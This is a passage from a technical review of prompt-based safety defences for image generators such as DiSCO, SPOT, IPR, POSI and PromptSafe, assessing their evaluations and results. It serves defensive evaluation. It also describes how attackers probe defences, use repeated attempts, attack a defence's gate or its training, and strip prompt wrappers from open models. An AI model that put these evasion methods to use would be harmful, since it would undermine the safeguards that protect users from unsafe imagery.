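IPR uses the image to decide what to change in the prompt. If an innocent prompt produces a picture of someone holding a gun, the refiner can revise the prompt to address the gun. SPOT's rewriting model never receives an image, and the judge returns only a score, so the next rewrite can't target what was wrong. SPOT uses the image mainly to keep failures from reaching the user.

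Checking the image can catch problems that reading the prompt misses. The developers generated one image from each of 1,000 unsafe CoProV2 prompts, without rewriting them, and selected the 50 prompts that the language model rated safest. The image judge rejected 21 of those 50 images, compared with 95.6% of all 1,000, so the text was still a useful guide.

SPOT does less to avoid unnecessary changes, because it rewrites prompts before generating any image. It changed 92% of the CoProV2 prompts, although only about half of the images from the original prompts would have been flagged. IPR could in principle avoid this, since it first generates an image from the unchanged prompt, but the smaller refiner still rewrote nearly every prompt.

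### When the vision-language model is wrong

The image judge will make some errors. *SafeVision* (2025) presents a vision-language model built to screen images and reports an average accuracy of 89.1% on yes-or-no tests, the highest of the vision-language models compared.

If the model wrongly considers an unsafe image safe, both loops stop and deliver it. In SPOT, repeated attempts don't remove this risk. Suppose that a share $u$ of the images made from rewritten prompts is unsafe, and that the judge accepts a share $m$ of the unsafe images and a share $a$ of the safe ones. Among accepted images, the unsafe share is

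$$\frac{u\,m}{u\,m+(1-u)\,a}.$$

With $u = 0.4$, $m = 0.05$ and $a = 0.9$, the unsafe share is about 3.6%. If better rewriting lowers $u$ to 0.1, the share falls to 0.6% with the same judge. This may be why a stronger language model made SPOT safer even though the image judge stayed the same. A very strict judge can also lower $a$ by rejecting most safe images, which raises the unsafe share unless $m$ falls with $a$.

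False alarms cause SPOT to make extra attempts and may make the picture look more like a children's book illustration. In IPR, they lead to an unnecessary rewrite, which can turn a safe image into an unsafe one. If this happens in the last round, the refiner does not inspect the new image. With a limit of three rounds, 85% of requests to the smaller refiner ended with an uninspected image, compared with 11% for the larger refiner. An operator could check the last image and withhold it if it fails, but this would mean refusing some requests.

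The order of the steps also matters on a closed service. IPR has to send the user's original prompt first, and if the service refuses it, the refiner has no image to work from. SPOT sends a prompt only after the text search, so it has a better chance of receiving an image to check.

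## Searching for a safe suffix after an unsafe image appears (DiSCO)

IPR and SPOT use a vision-language model to evaluate images. DiSCO (Distribution-Guided Contrastive Suffix Optimization) instead compares images with a few dozen labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues published it in August 2026 and have since revised it. DiSCO acts only after a detector has flagged an image. It then searches for words to add to the end of the user's prompt. Unlike PromptGuard's fixed vectors, this suffix is ordinary text chosen for that prompt, and the method trains no model.

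### Scoring an image against labelled examples

The operator first prepares two sets of reference images for the system it wants to protect, which may be a bare generator or one that already has a defence. The system makes images from I2P prompts, people label them, and the operator keeps 25 safe and 25 unsafe ones.

Zhang and colleagues did this for eight systems. Three annotators labelled 562 images as safe, unsafe or uncertain, and all three agreed on 81.0% of the 510 images that none of them had marked uncertain. Only 172 images received three votes for "unsafe". The eight systems needed 200 unsafe references, so at least 28 of these had only a two-to-one majority.

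During the search, CLIP's image encoder $\phi$ turns each trial image $\hat x$ into a vector. The score for a candidate prompt $\hat p$, which is the user's prompt plus a possible suffix, is

$$J(\hat p)=\frac{1-\lambda}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\cos\big(\phi(\hat x),\phi(x_i^+)\big)-\frac{\lambda}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\cos\big(\phi(\hat x),\phi(x_j^-)\big).$$

At each step, the program randomly draws $R = 8$ images $x_i^+$ from the safe set and $R = 8$ images $x_j^-$ from the unsafe set. The weight λ is normally 0.5, so the score is half the difference between the two average similarities.

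Suppose there are only two references of each kind. The image from the first candidate has similarities of 0.70 and 0.60 to the safe references and 0.50 and 0.40 to the unsafe ones. For the second candidate, the similarities are 0.80 and 0.70 to the safe references and 0.75 and 0.65 to the unsafe ones. The scores are

$$0.5\times0.65-0.5\times0.45=0.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\times0.75-0.5\times0.70=0.025.$$

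The first candidate wins, although its image is less similar to the safe references. A nude portrait and a clothed one can share a pose, a setting and a painting style, so an unsafe image may closely resemble many safe ones.

The score does not measure whether the image still matches the user's request. DiSCO keeps the user's words in the prompt and relies on them to preserve the subject.

### Building the suffix one token at a time

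The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 proposes the suffix by continuing the user's prompt. It first suggests four possible next tokens. The generator makes one image for each, and the program scores them. From then on, the program keeps the four best prompts, asks for four continuations of each, and generates and scores 16 new images. This procedure, which carries several partial solutions forward at once, is called beam search. It stops after 12 tokens, so the number of trial images for one flagged prompt is

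$$4+(11\times16)=180.$$

Each trial image gets only four denoising steps, so it is rough but quick to make. The generator then makes the final image from the highest-scoring prompt, using its usual number of steps. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any check of this final image, so the user receives it even if it is unsafe.

The added words mostly describe a calm or neutral scene. Examples from an earlier version of the paper include "peacefulness", "nature scene of the forest and lake" and "atmosphere with no people, copy space". The last phrase resembles a stock-photo caption, where "copy space" means an empty area for text.

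### The measured reduction

Zhang and colleagues tested DiSCO on four undefended generators and on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of four defences: the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, SAFREE, RECE and ESD. They used four published sets of adversarial prompts, all designed to produce nude images: Ring-A-Bell (95 prompts), UnlearnDiffAtk (81), MMA-Diffusion (812) and P4D (451). The table shows the attack success rate before and after DiSCO, measured by NudeNet. The rates with DiSCO are averages of three runs.

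| System | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 89.5% → 73.7% | 67.9% → 46.5% | 76.7% → 50.6% | 34.1% → 14.1% | 67.1% → 46.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 86.3% → 73.7% | 40.7% → 19.3% | 21.2% → 8.2% | 22.6% → 11.1% | 42.7% → 28.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 45.3% → 26.7% | 16.0% → 7.0% | 5.4% → 1.8% | 8.9% → 3.8% | 18.9% → 9.8% |
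| Flux | 93.7% → 63.9% | 38.3% → 15.2% | 11.9% → 2.8% | 18.8% → 6.7% | 40.7% → 22.1% |
| 1.4 with Safe Latent Diffusion | 72.6% → 48.4% | 30.9% → 14.4% | 52.5% → 27.7% | 6.7% → 1.5% | 40.7% → 23.0% |
| 1.4 with SAFREE | 52.6% → 27.0% | 22.2% → 10.7% | 33.6% → 11.5% | 4.9% → 1.3% | 28.3% → 12.6% |
| 1.4 with RECE | 3.2% → 0.4% | 11.1% → 4.1% | 32.0% → 10.0% | 4.4% → 1.5% | 12.7% → 4.0% |
| 1.4 with ESD | 23.2% → 13.0% | 14.8% → 4.5% | 6.2% → 1.0% | 2.7% → 0.6% | 11.7% → 4.8% |

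Across all eight systems, the mean rate fell from 32.9% to 18.8%, a relative reduction of about 43%. This mean weights each prompt set equally, although MMA-Diffusion has ten times as many prompts as UnlearnDiffAtk. If every prompt counted equally, the rate would fall from about 26.5% to 13.2%, a larger relative reduction of about 50%.

Results varied widely around the mean. Nearly three quarters of the images that Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated from Ring-A-Bell prompts were still unsafe after DiSCO was applied, compared with only 2.8% of those that Flux generated from MMA-Diffusion prompts. An operator therefore can't use the mean to predict how well DiSCO would work against a particular attack.

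The relative reduction was 37.3% on undefended generators and 52.5% on defended ones, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that DiSCO works best as an addition to another defence. In percentage points, however, the rate fell more on undefended generators (about 16) than on defended ones (about 12). Combining DiSCO with another defence does give the lowest rates, such as 4.0% with RECE. But on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each of the four other defences alone had a lower average rate than DiSCO alone, so someone who controls the generator would do better to install one of those first. Customers who can send only text don't have that choice, and the main comparison doesn't include another text-only defence such as POSI or VALOR.

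### Other prompts and other kinds of harm

The reference images all come from I2P prompts, so DiSCO might work less well on prompts written differently. Zhang and colleagues kept the same reference images and tried DiSCO on 181 prompts from SneakyPrompt that GPT-4 wrote, and on 200 from SafeGen that are automatic captions of real sexual images.

| Systems | SneakyPrompt, relative reduction | SafeGen, relative reduction |
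|---|---|---|
| Four undefended generators | 47.1% | 38.2% |
| Four defended versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 80.1% | 69.0% |

These reductions are at least as large as those in the main test, which is good evidence that the reference images also work on prompts other than the ones that produced them. The results again varied by system. On SneakyPrompt, the rate fell from 63.5% to 30.4% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 8.3% to 7.9% for Stable Diffusion 3.

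Another test used ordinary I2P prompts in all seven harm categories, with Q16 as the judge and only the four defended systems.

| Defence on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Without DiSCO | With DiSCO |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 9.8% | 3.1% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| RECE | 35.6% | 18.4% |
| ESD | 31.7% | 15.1% |

The rate fell in every category with every defence, most for sexual and hateful content and least for violence. Shocking images had the highest remaining rate, at 29.8% with RECE. One set of 25 unsafe images therefore seems to cover more than nudity. This evidence is weaker than the nudity results, because Q16 and DiSCO's score both rely on CLIP and may share its weaknesses.

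### Why the reported rate cannot rise

DiSCO searches for a suffix only when NudeNet flags a prompt's first image. Zhang and colleagues count all other prompts as safe both before and after the search, and keep them in the total. The measured rate of unsafe images therefore can't rise. It stays the same if the search fails on every flagged prompt, and falls if the search succeeds on even one.

The test applies DiSCO only to prompts whose first image fails the safety check. This matches how an operator would use it, since images that pass go straight to the user. But it also gives every failed prompt a second attempt, which the system without DiSCO doesn't get. Zhang and colleagues define their target as prompts that produce unsafe images at least half the time, yet the test selects prompts from one image. A prompt that produces an unsafe image one time in ten will be treated if its first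 image happens to be unsafe, and its next image will probably be safe whatever DiSCO adds.

NudeNet both selects the prompts that DiSCO treats and scores the results, so its errors can count as successes. If NudeNet wrongly flags a picture of a swimmer and then passes DiSCO's replacement picture of a swimmer, the study records one fewer successful attack, although neither picture was unsafe. If NudeNet misses an unsafe image, the study counts it as safe both with and without DiSCO, and DiSCO never searches for a safe suffix.

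People labelled the reference images for DiSCO's search, so the search did not depend on NudeNet and could not exploit NudeNet's weaknesses. POSI, by contrast, was trained directly on Q16's scores.

### What the search adds to a random suffix

As a control, Zhang and colleagues compared DiSCO's suffixes with random ones added without any search. They used 340 adversarial prompts whose first image from Stable Diffusion 1.4 was unsafe, so the starting unsafe rate is 100%.

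| Prompts | Random suffix | DiSCO |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 83.6% | 68.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 76.7% | 69.0% |
| P4D | 51.0% | 38.0% |
| All 340 | 73.2% | 63.1% |

Random suffixes made 26.8% of the images safe, and the search made 36.9% safe, so random suffixes alone achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement. The remaining ten percentage points are a real gain, since the standard deviation across the three runs was only about two points for each method. But the search used 180 trial images per prompt to achieve that gain.

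If random suffixes worked at the same rates on all the flagged prompts, they would lower the average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 67.1% to about 53%. DiSCO lowered it to 46.2%. Zhang and colleagues write that guided selection, rather than just adding tokens, drives the gains. Their control supports a more modest claim, that guided selection improves on random suffixes, which would already account for most of the reduction.

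They also tested each part of the score. When DiSCO used only the safe references, 73.0% of the images remained unsafe, no better than with random suffixes. With only the unsafe references, 63.8% remained unsafe, a difference of 0.7 points from the full score. That is well within the variation between runs, so the safe references may contribute little. The origin of the references also mattered little. A pool that NudeNet and Q16 had selected automatically from over 1,000 images left 63.4% of the images unsafe.

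Longer suffixes helped more than wider searches, but even with a 32-token suffix and 500 trial images per prompt, 56.5% of the images were still unsafe. A likely reason is that the harmful wording, which a rewriter can delete, stays in the prompt, and a few added words have to counteract it.

### Whether a new image would have been enough

As with VALOR's suffix, adding a random suffix also means generating a new image, so the control can't separate the effect of the suffix from the effect of redrawing. Zhang and colleagues do not report the test that would isolate the effect of redrawing, which is to regenerate the flagged image from the same prompt with different random noise.

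It is possible to calculate the most that redrawing could achieve. Suppose prompt $p$ produces an unsafe image with probability $q_p$. If a service redraws every flagged image once, the user receives an unsafe image only when both draws are unsafe, which has probability $q_p^2$. Averaged over the prompts, this can't be lower than the square of the original rate:

$$\overline{q^2}\ \ge\ \bar q^{\,2}$$

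If every prompt fails half the time, one redraw lowers the failure rate from 50% to 25%. If half the prompts always fail and the others never do, the rate stays at 50%. Real sets of prompts fall between these two cases.

DiSCO clearly beat this limit in a few cases. With Ring-A-Bell on Flux, redrawing could at best lower the rate from 93.7% to 87.8%, while DiSCO lowered it to 63.9%. With MMA-Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.4, redrawing could at best reach 58.8%, and DiSCO reached 50.6%. With SneakyPrompt on the same generator, the figures are 40.3% and 30.4%. If the measured starting rates are close to the true ones, the added words must have helped in these cases.

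In 25 of the 32 combinations in the main table, however, DiSCO's rate is above the limit, so the results don't rule out that a single redraw would have done as well. A single redraw probably would have done worse in many of them, because the prompts in a set are unlikely to be equally risky, but the limit doesn't show how much worse.

By the same calculation, random suffixes may have done nothing except give the generator another try. When prompts that have already failed once are redrawn, the share that remains unsafe is at least as high as the set's original unsafe rate. For MMA-Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.4, that minimum is 76.7%, the same share that random suffixes left unsafe. For Ring-A-Bell, the minimum is 89.5%, and random suffixes left 88.6%. For the other two sets, random suffixes left well above the minimum.

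Chance may also explain part of DiSCO's larger relative reduction on defended systems. A defence that makes unsafe images rarer may leave more prompts that produce them only occasionally, and a redraw is most likely to fix these prompts. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that the defence has already moved the generator's output towards safe images, leaving a smaller gap for DiSCO to close. Redrawing images from the same prompts without a suffix would help to separate the two explanations.

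### What happens to the user's request

To measure how DiSCO affects ordinary requests, Zhang and colleagues applied it to 100 harmless COCO captions. The CLIP score fell by 4.7% on average for the undefended generators and by 5.6% for the defended ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 it fell from 26.5 to 25.1, close to the loss Yuan and colleagues measured for POSI. The average loss would be much smaller in normal use, because DiSCO changes a request only if its first image is flagged.

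The harmless captions don't show how well DiSCO preserves a request when it adds a suffix. An earlier version of the paper compares prompts with and without the suffix and finds a CLIP text similarity of 0.84 to 0.92. This is weak evidence, because the new prompt contains all of the old one and is bound to be similar. The image can still lose the requested subject. Zhang and colleagues report that some suffixes bring in subjects that are very common in the training data, such as the Minions from the animated films, which dominate the image. They suggest adding a term to the score that rewards closeness to the original prompt.

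### Running time and access

The earlier version of the paper also gives running times for a longer search, with 16 tokens and 256 trial images. On one A100 graphics processor, Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 1.6 seconds to generate an image, and the search took another 210 seconds. Using four denoising steps per trial image instead of 50 cut the search to 33.8 seconds. At that speed, the current default of 180 trial images would take about 24 seconds if the time is proportional to the number of images. This is slow for a waiting user, but the average computation per request could be small. If one request in a hundred is flagged, the service generates an average of 1.8 trial images per request. It can also store the suffix and reuse it if the same prompt comes back.

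In that timing test, only 7.1% to 8.6% of the images from Ring-A-Bell prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 were unsafe after DiSCO, compared with 73.7% in the latest tests. The four extra tokens can't explain the difference, since even 32-token suffixes leave more than half of the initially unsafe prompts unsafe there. The prompts or the detector's settings probably differed too, so older figures quoted elsewhere can't safely be combined with the newer ones.

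The same earlier version also describes a test against APT, an attack that uses a language model to add a harmful suffix. DiSCO then adds its own suffix after the harmful one. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt APT because it had no official public code.

| Generator | Original prompts | With APT | With APT and DiSCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 24.5% | 38.5% | 12.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 12.3% | 26.3% | 13.6% |
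| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.3% | 10.4% | 3.0% |
| Flux | 12.6% | 23.5% | 6.3% |

DiSCO lowered the NudeNet rate below its pre-attack level on three of these generators and all four defended systems. The CLIP score also fell. On Flux, for example, it went from 0.26 for the original prompts to 0.22. Some of that loss comes from removing nudity. APT's suffixes were not written to defeat DiSCO, so the test doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the defence.

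Zhang and colleagues call DiSCO strictly black-box, but all the systems they tested run on open models, and the method would be harder to use on a closed service. Making the quick trial images requires control over the number of denoising steps. Without that control, a customer would have to generate, and probably pay for, 180 full images per flagged prompt. The service might block the search, as it might block a search for one fixed phrase. The customer also needs 25 unsafe images for the reference set, and a service with a good output filter will seldom return any.

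### Withholding the flagged image instead

DiSCO needs a detector to trigger its search. An operator with a detector could instead refuse to deliver the flagged image, without searching for a suffix or generating more images.

Black Forest Labs, the company that makes Flux, already withholds images that its moderation system flags, according to its help page *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* (updated June 2026). The page advises customers to rephrase the prompt and describe what they want more specifically.

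The table compares the options for 100 adversarial prompts, using the averages from the main test. "Safe" and "unsafe" are NudeNet's classifications. The last row adds a second check that the published version of DiSCO does not include.

| Policy | Safe image | Unsafe image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver every image | 67.1 | 32.9 | 0 |
| Withhold flagged images | 67.1 | 0 | 32.9 |
| DiSCO | 81.2 | 18.8 | 0 |
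| DiSCO, then withhold flagged images | 81.2 | 0 | 18.8 |

By the detector's standard, withholding an image that fails is safer than using DiSCO, which delivers a replacement that also fails in more than half of these cases. An operator who uses DiSCO should therefore check the final image and withhold it if it fails. The search would then produce about 14 more deliverable images per 100 prompts and require roughly 420 trial images for each additional image.

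Some of those 14 images might not be safe. If NudeNet catches only 75% of unsafe images and flags no safe ones, the 18.8 images flagged after DiSCO imply about 25 unsafe images in total. Around six of the 14 would then be unsafe ones that NudeNet missed. The 75% recall is an assumption, but any detector that misses some unsafe images will have this problem. Withholding the image avoids it for flagged prompts because the user receives no second image.

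DiSCO gives the user a picture instead of a refusal, and how much that matters depends on who is asking. Someone whose innocent request happened to produce a nude figure has a good claim to a substitute, but someone who wrote an adversarial prompt to get nudity does not. The test on ordinary I2P prompts is closer to the innocent case. With SAFREE installed, DiSCO produced an image that passed Q16 for about 16 more prompts in every 100. The test did not measure whether users would have been satisfied with those pictures.

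Refusals can also lead people to remove the safeguard. In *Potential NSFW content was detected in one or more images*, a post on a discussion page for Stable Diffusion 1.4, Ventura describes getting a black image for every prompt, even "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse". He decided that the filter was too aggressive and disabled it. A technical fault could also explain why the message appeared for every prompt, but a user who gets only a black image can't tell which is the cause.

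The error message that Ventura quotes includes the advice to try again "with a different prompt and/or seed". A different seed gives the generator different starting noise, and the tests of DiSCO did not include a redraw of this kind. A service could automatically redraw a flagged image two or three times, check each attempt, and withhold the result if all of them fail. It could reserve the 180-image search for requests that still fail, or omit the search if the extra pictures don't justify the computation.

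## How the defences hold against attackers who adapt

Giving a flagged request another try also helps someone who keeps trying to get an unsafe image. Most tests of prompt defences use prompts that researchers fixed in advance, so they don't measure what happens when an attacker studies the responses and rewords the request.

### Four kinds of test

Tests of a prompt defence differ in how far the attacker can respond to it. In order of difficulty, they are:

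1. Ordinary unsafe prompts. Researchers use requests that nobody wrote to defeat a safeguard, such as those in I2P.
2. Borrowed adversarial prompts. Researchers take prompts that someone made to defeat a different system and run them unchanged on the new defence.
3. A probing attacker. The attacker sends prompts to the defended system itself, looks at the images and chooses the next prompt accordingly.
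4. An informed attacker. The attacker also knows how the defence works and may have a copy to practise on.

The largest step is from reusing existing prompts to probing the defence under test, because only a probing attacker searches for that defence's weak points. *SafeText* (2025), by Hu, Jiang and Gong, includes such a test of its defence, which adjusts a generator's text encoder. The evaluation uses SneakyPrompt, an automated attack, to make separate adversarial prompts for each model, protected or not. Prompts made only for the unprotected model might have failed on the protected one simply because they were not made for it.

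### The average and the worst case

The general formula for these defences, as Zhang and colleagues write it, averages the probability of an unsafe image over all the prompts a system receives. An attacker picks the prompt, and so aims for

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{P}_{x\sim S(D(p))}\big[\mathrm{SafeImg}(x)=0\big].$$

As before, $D(p)$ is the text that the defence produces from prompt $p$, and $S$ is the system that turns that text into an image $x$.

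The average rate of unsafe images can be much lower than the rate for the worst prompt. Suppose 99 prompts each produce an unsafe image 1% of the time and one prompt does so 90% of the time. The average is only 1.9%, but an attacker who finds the last prompt gets an unsafe image in nine attempts out of ten.

The most effective attack prompt succeeds at least as often as the average prompt in a test set, so a published average can show that a defence is weak but can't rule out that an attacker will do better. Nobody can calculate the most effective prompt's success rate, because there are far too many possible prompts. In practice, an attacker's success depends on how many attempts the system allows and how much each response reveals. A more useful result would be the share of attackers' goals achieved within a stated number of queries, with and without the defence.

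A defence can also handle some kinds of request much worse than its average suggests. In *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting prompts cut the share flagged as unsafe by 57.3 percentage points for direct requests, but only 10.8 points when the harmful content was text to be drawn in the image.

VALOR, IPR and SPOT also check finished images, so an attacker has to produce an unsafe image that the checker accepts. A checker that misses 5% of unsafe images gives good protection if its mistakes are random, but much less if they are concentrated in certain kinds of picture, because an attacker can probe for those kinds.

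### Repeated attempts

POSI's reduction in the share of inappropriate images, from 0.49 to 0.24, shows how repetition weakens a defence. If all images were independent and equally risky, the chance of at least one inappropriate image in ten would be

$$1-(1-0.49)^{10}\approx 99.9\% \qquad\text{without POSI, and}\qquad 1-(1-0.24)^{10}\approx 93.6\% \qquad\text{with it.}$$

Halving the rate of inappropriate images does little to stop someone who is willing to generate ten images. It does double the average number needed to get the first inappropriate one, from about two to about four.

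The same calculation for lower rates shows how low the rate must be before repeated attempts stop being worthwhile. The 2.4% is PromptSafe's average in its main test. The 0.87% is the share of violating images OpenAI measured for the instant mode of Images 2.0 after blocking.

| Unsafe rate per image | At least one in 10 images | At least one in 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
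| 24% | 93.6% | Almost 100% |
| 2.4% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| 0.87% | 8.4% | 58.3% |

Neither assumption holds for real prompts. Some prompts are riskier than others. In Wu and colleagues' results for POSI, the rate was 0.29 for harassment and shocking content but 0.17 for violence, and prompts within a category differ too. The images also aren't independent. Ten images made from one prompt share its subject and perhaps the same rewrite, so nine safe images make it more likely that the tenth will be safe.

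Both facts make repeating a single prompt less useful. In the extreme case, 24% of prompts would always produce an inappropriate image and the rest never would. An attacker who picked a prompt at random would then have a 24% chance of success whether they generated one image or ten.

An attacker who changes the prompt each time avoids this disadvantage. With ten prompts drawn at random from the same collection and one image generated from each, the chance of success returns to 93.6%, however unevenly the risk is spread across them. An attacker who drops prompts that give harmless images and refines those that come close should do better still. The calculation also counts the classifiers' false alarms as successes, so these figures don't predict success rates against a real service.

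### What borrowed adversarial prompts measure

Yuan and colleagues included adversarial prompts from SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion in their comparison of defences. The table shows some of these results beside those for NSFW-200, a set of plainly worded sexual prompts from the SneakyPrompt project. Each figure is the share of images that the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier flagged.

| Defence on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NSFW-200 | SneakyPrompt, natural words | SneakyPrompt, invented words | MMA-Diffusion |
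|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 52.3% | 46.2% | 82.9% |
| Output filter | 15.7% | 20.1% | 20.1% | 24.1% |
| SafeGen | 2.2% | 15.1% | 13.6% | 6.5% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 1.8% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 11.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 36.3% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 55.8% |
| POSI | 45.2% | 31.7% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| PromptGuard | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 5.5% |

On the unprotected generator, the SneakyPrompt prompts produced fewer unsafe images than the plain ones. SneakyPrompt looks for wording that gets past a safety filter while keeping the meaning, and the rewording probably weakens the prompt's effect. When a generator has no filter to get past, such prompts are therefore a milder test than direct requests. The rate of unsafe images with POSI also fell, but this does not show that POSI resists attacks better than it resists ordinary requests.

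The output filter, SafeGen and Unified Concept Editing did worse on the adversarial prompts than on the plain ones. SafeGen's rate rose from 2.2% to 15.1%, although it had done nearly as well as PromptGuard on NSFW-200. The ranking of defences can therefore differ between ordinary and adversarial prompts, and it could change again with prompts made for each defence.

PromptGuard had the lowest rate of unsafe images on all three adversarial sets. LlavaGuard, the second automatic judge, flagged 9.6% of its images on MMA-Diffusion, more than the first judge did, but both flagged close to none on SneakyPrompt. Jing and colleagues also tested PromptGuard on MMA-Diffusion, where it cut the rate from 88.0% to 3.0%. Their own PromptSafe cut it to 1.5%. Two teams have thus found strong protection against people who copy published adversarial prompts, who are a realistic concern because copying takes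 little skill.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the soft prompt has learned "robust, high-level safety representations" that work on deliberately altered inputs. The results support this for inputs altered to attack a different target. The researchers list the SneakyPrompt prompts among their datasets, which suggests that they did not remake them for each defence. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 199 prompts, and a score of zero failures in 199 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, and under the same assumptions as before, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

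Some borrowed sets of adversarial prompts rarely produce unsafe images even without a defence. Jing and colleagues made 200 prompts with two published attack techniques, and PromptSafe lowered the unsafe rate from 13.75% to 1.25% for one technique and from 8.40% to 0.42% for the other. These are large relative reductions, but the adversarial prompts were much less effective to begin with than the ordinary harmful prompts in the main test, 38.2% of which led unprotected Stable Diffusion to produce unsafe images.

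### PromptSafe's adaptive tests

Jing and colleagues (2025) also tested PromptSafe against attackers who know how it works, separately attacking its learned vectors and the gate that sets the vectors' strength.

In both tests, the attacker has access to the system's internals and does not rely on the wording of prompts. One attacker interferes with the training of the vectors, so the operator installs a defence that is already damaged. The other alters the numerical encoding of each prompt, which the gate classifies.

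| | No attack | Attack on the vectors' training | Attack on the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images | 6.25% | 9.13% | 11.00% |
| CLIP score on harmless captions | 26.10 | 26.16 | 24.59 |

The starting rate of 6.25% is higher than PromptSafe's main result of 2.4%. The researchers trained the vectors for this test in 500 steps with the safety weight λ at 0.7. In another of their tests, that setting left 6.0% of images from sexual prompts unsafe. This version was probably weaker from the start, so its results shouldn't be subtracted from the main ones.

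An attack that damaged the training raised the rate of unsafe images by almost half. The figures are consistent with 50 flagged images out of 800 before the attack and 73 after it, a difference that chance alone would produce only about 3% of the time if the images were independent. Harmless pictures were unaffected, so an operator who checked only the quality of ordinary images would not notice the damage.

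Attacking the gate did more harm, reducing its accuracy on malicious prompts from 99.1% to 69.6% and their average toxicity score from 0.99 to 0.59. On harmless prompts, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 81.5% and the average score rose from 0.07 to 0.34. The vectors therefore became weaker on malicious prompts and stronger on harmless ones, which explains why ordinary pictures also became worse. Someone who only wants unsafe images would have no reason to cause the effect on harmless prompts.

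The unsafe rate rose less than the gate's errors would suggest. If the roughly 30% of malicious prompts that the gate misclassified had received no protection, they would have produced unsafe images at the unprotected rate of 38.2%. With the others staying at 6.25%, the total would have been about 16%, but the measured rate was 11.00%. Vectors at reduced strength may still give some protection, although the two tests may also have used different prompts.

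An ordinary customer of an image service couldn't carry out either attack, because customers have no access to the training process or to the numbers that pass between the encoder and the gate. An employee or a compromised supplier might have that access. Anyone running PromptSafe on their own computer would also have it, but could simply leave the vectors out.

The tests are more useful for measuring how much the defence depends on each part than for setting an upper limit on what an attacker can do with text. The alterations had to stay within a fixed distance of existing prompts, whereas a user can write any sentence. Jing and colleagues also report averages over a set of prompts, so the worst case is unknown even in these tests. The abstract's claim of "resilience under adaptive adversarial attacks" is fair for these two attacks, since the rates stayed well below those of an unprotected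 generator, but it doesn't extend to a persistent user who knows about the gate.

### The tests behind each defence

The table gives the hardest kind of test in each defence's main results.

| Defence | Prompts | Hardest kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | I2P and template prompts | Ordinary unsafe prompts |
| POSI | I2P and template prompts | Ordinary unsafe prompts |
| PromptGuard | I2P, NSFW-200 and three adversarial sets | Borrowed adversarial prompts |
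| PromptSan | I2P | Ordinary unsafe prompts |
| PromptSafe | The same four categories as PromptGuard, and several adversarial sets | Informed attacker with access inside the system |
| VALOR | I2P, 4chan prompts and four adversarial sets | Borrowed adversarial prompts |
| IPR | I2P and template prompts | Ordinary unsafe prompts |
| SPOT | CoProV2, I2P and prompts from *Unsafe Diffusion* | Ordinary unsafe prompts |
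| DiSCO | Four adversarial sets and two other sets | Borrowed adversarial prompts |

The appendices to the POSI and DiSCO papers don't add a harder kind of test.

Borrowed prompt sets vary in difficulty. DiSCO's four sets include P4D, which targets generators that already have safety mechanisms, and UnlearnDiffAtk, which targets models after concept removal. These prompts have overcome some defence, but they were not designed to overcome DiSCO, which lowered the average attack success rate from 32.9% to 18.8%.

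DiSCO's test against the APT attack is a little closer to an adaptive test. Zhang and colleagues write that APT "approximates an attacker that competes with DiSCO in its own optimization space", since both add a suffix. But APT finishes its suffix before DiSCO starts. A real attacker would see the image produced with DiSCO and could try a new prompt.

The table has no entry for a probing attacker who can only send text, which is the attacker a commercial service should expect because every customer has that access. PromptSafe's informed attacker has much more access, and tests with borrowed prompts involve no attacker who adapts. A suitable test would give the attacker a fixed number of queries, keep the defence on throughout and have people judge the final images. It would also have to include the service's image checks and refusals, because these change both what gets through and what the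 attacker learns.

### What changing the prompt leaves in place

A prompt defence is a wrapper around a generator. On a commercial service, the operator runs the wrapper and customers can't remove it. Anyone running an open model themselves can bypass the defence without an adversarial prompt, by leaving out PromptGuard's vectors, sending the original prompt instead of POSI's rewrite or turning off VALOR's checks. The generator then works as it did before the defence was added.

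Publishing a safety prompt with an open model can still be worthwhile because it protects people who keep the default settings and don't want unsafe images. It does nothing to stop deliberate misuse, so a developer worried about that has to change the weights or not publish them.

Changing a model's weights helps only partly. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which concepts remained in a model after attempts to remove them, and give this as one reason why defended systems still produce unsafe images. Yuan and colleagues cite Patronus, a system meant to protect a generator even from people who have its weights, by building moderation into the model and hardening it. A prompt defence can't offer this protection because it leaves the generator unchanged, which is also its main advantage.

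Even on a closed service, the generator itself is unchanged, so the defence has to handle every wording that leads to unsafe content. That includes wordings in other languages and references that nobody thought of when writing the instruction or choosing the training prompts.

Each response gives the attacker some information. A refusal shows that the system blocked the request. An image generated from a rewritten prompt shows more, because the attacker can compare it with the request and infer what the defence removed. This is easier if the service displays the rewritten prompt.

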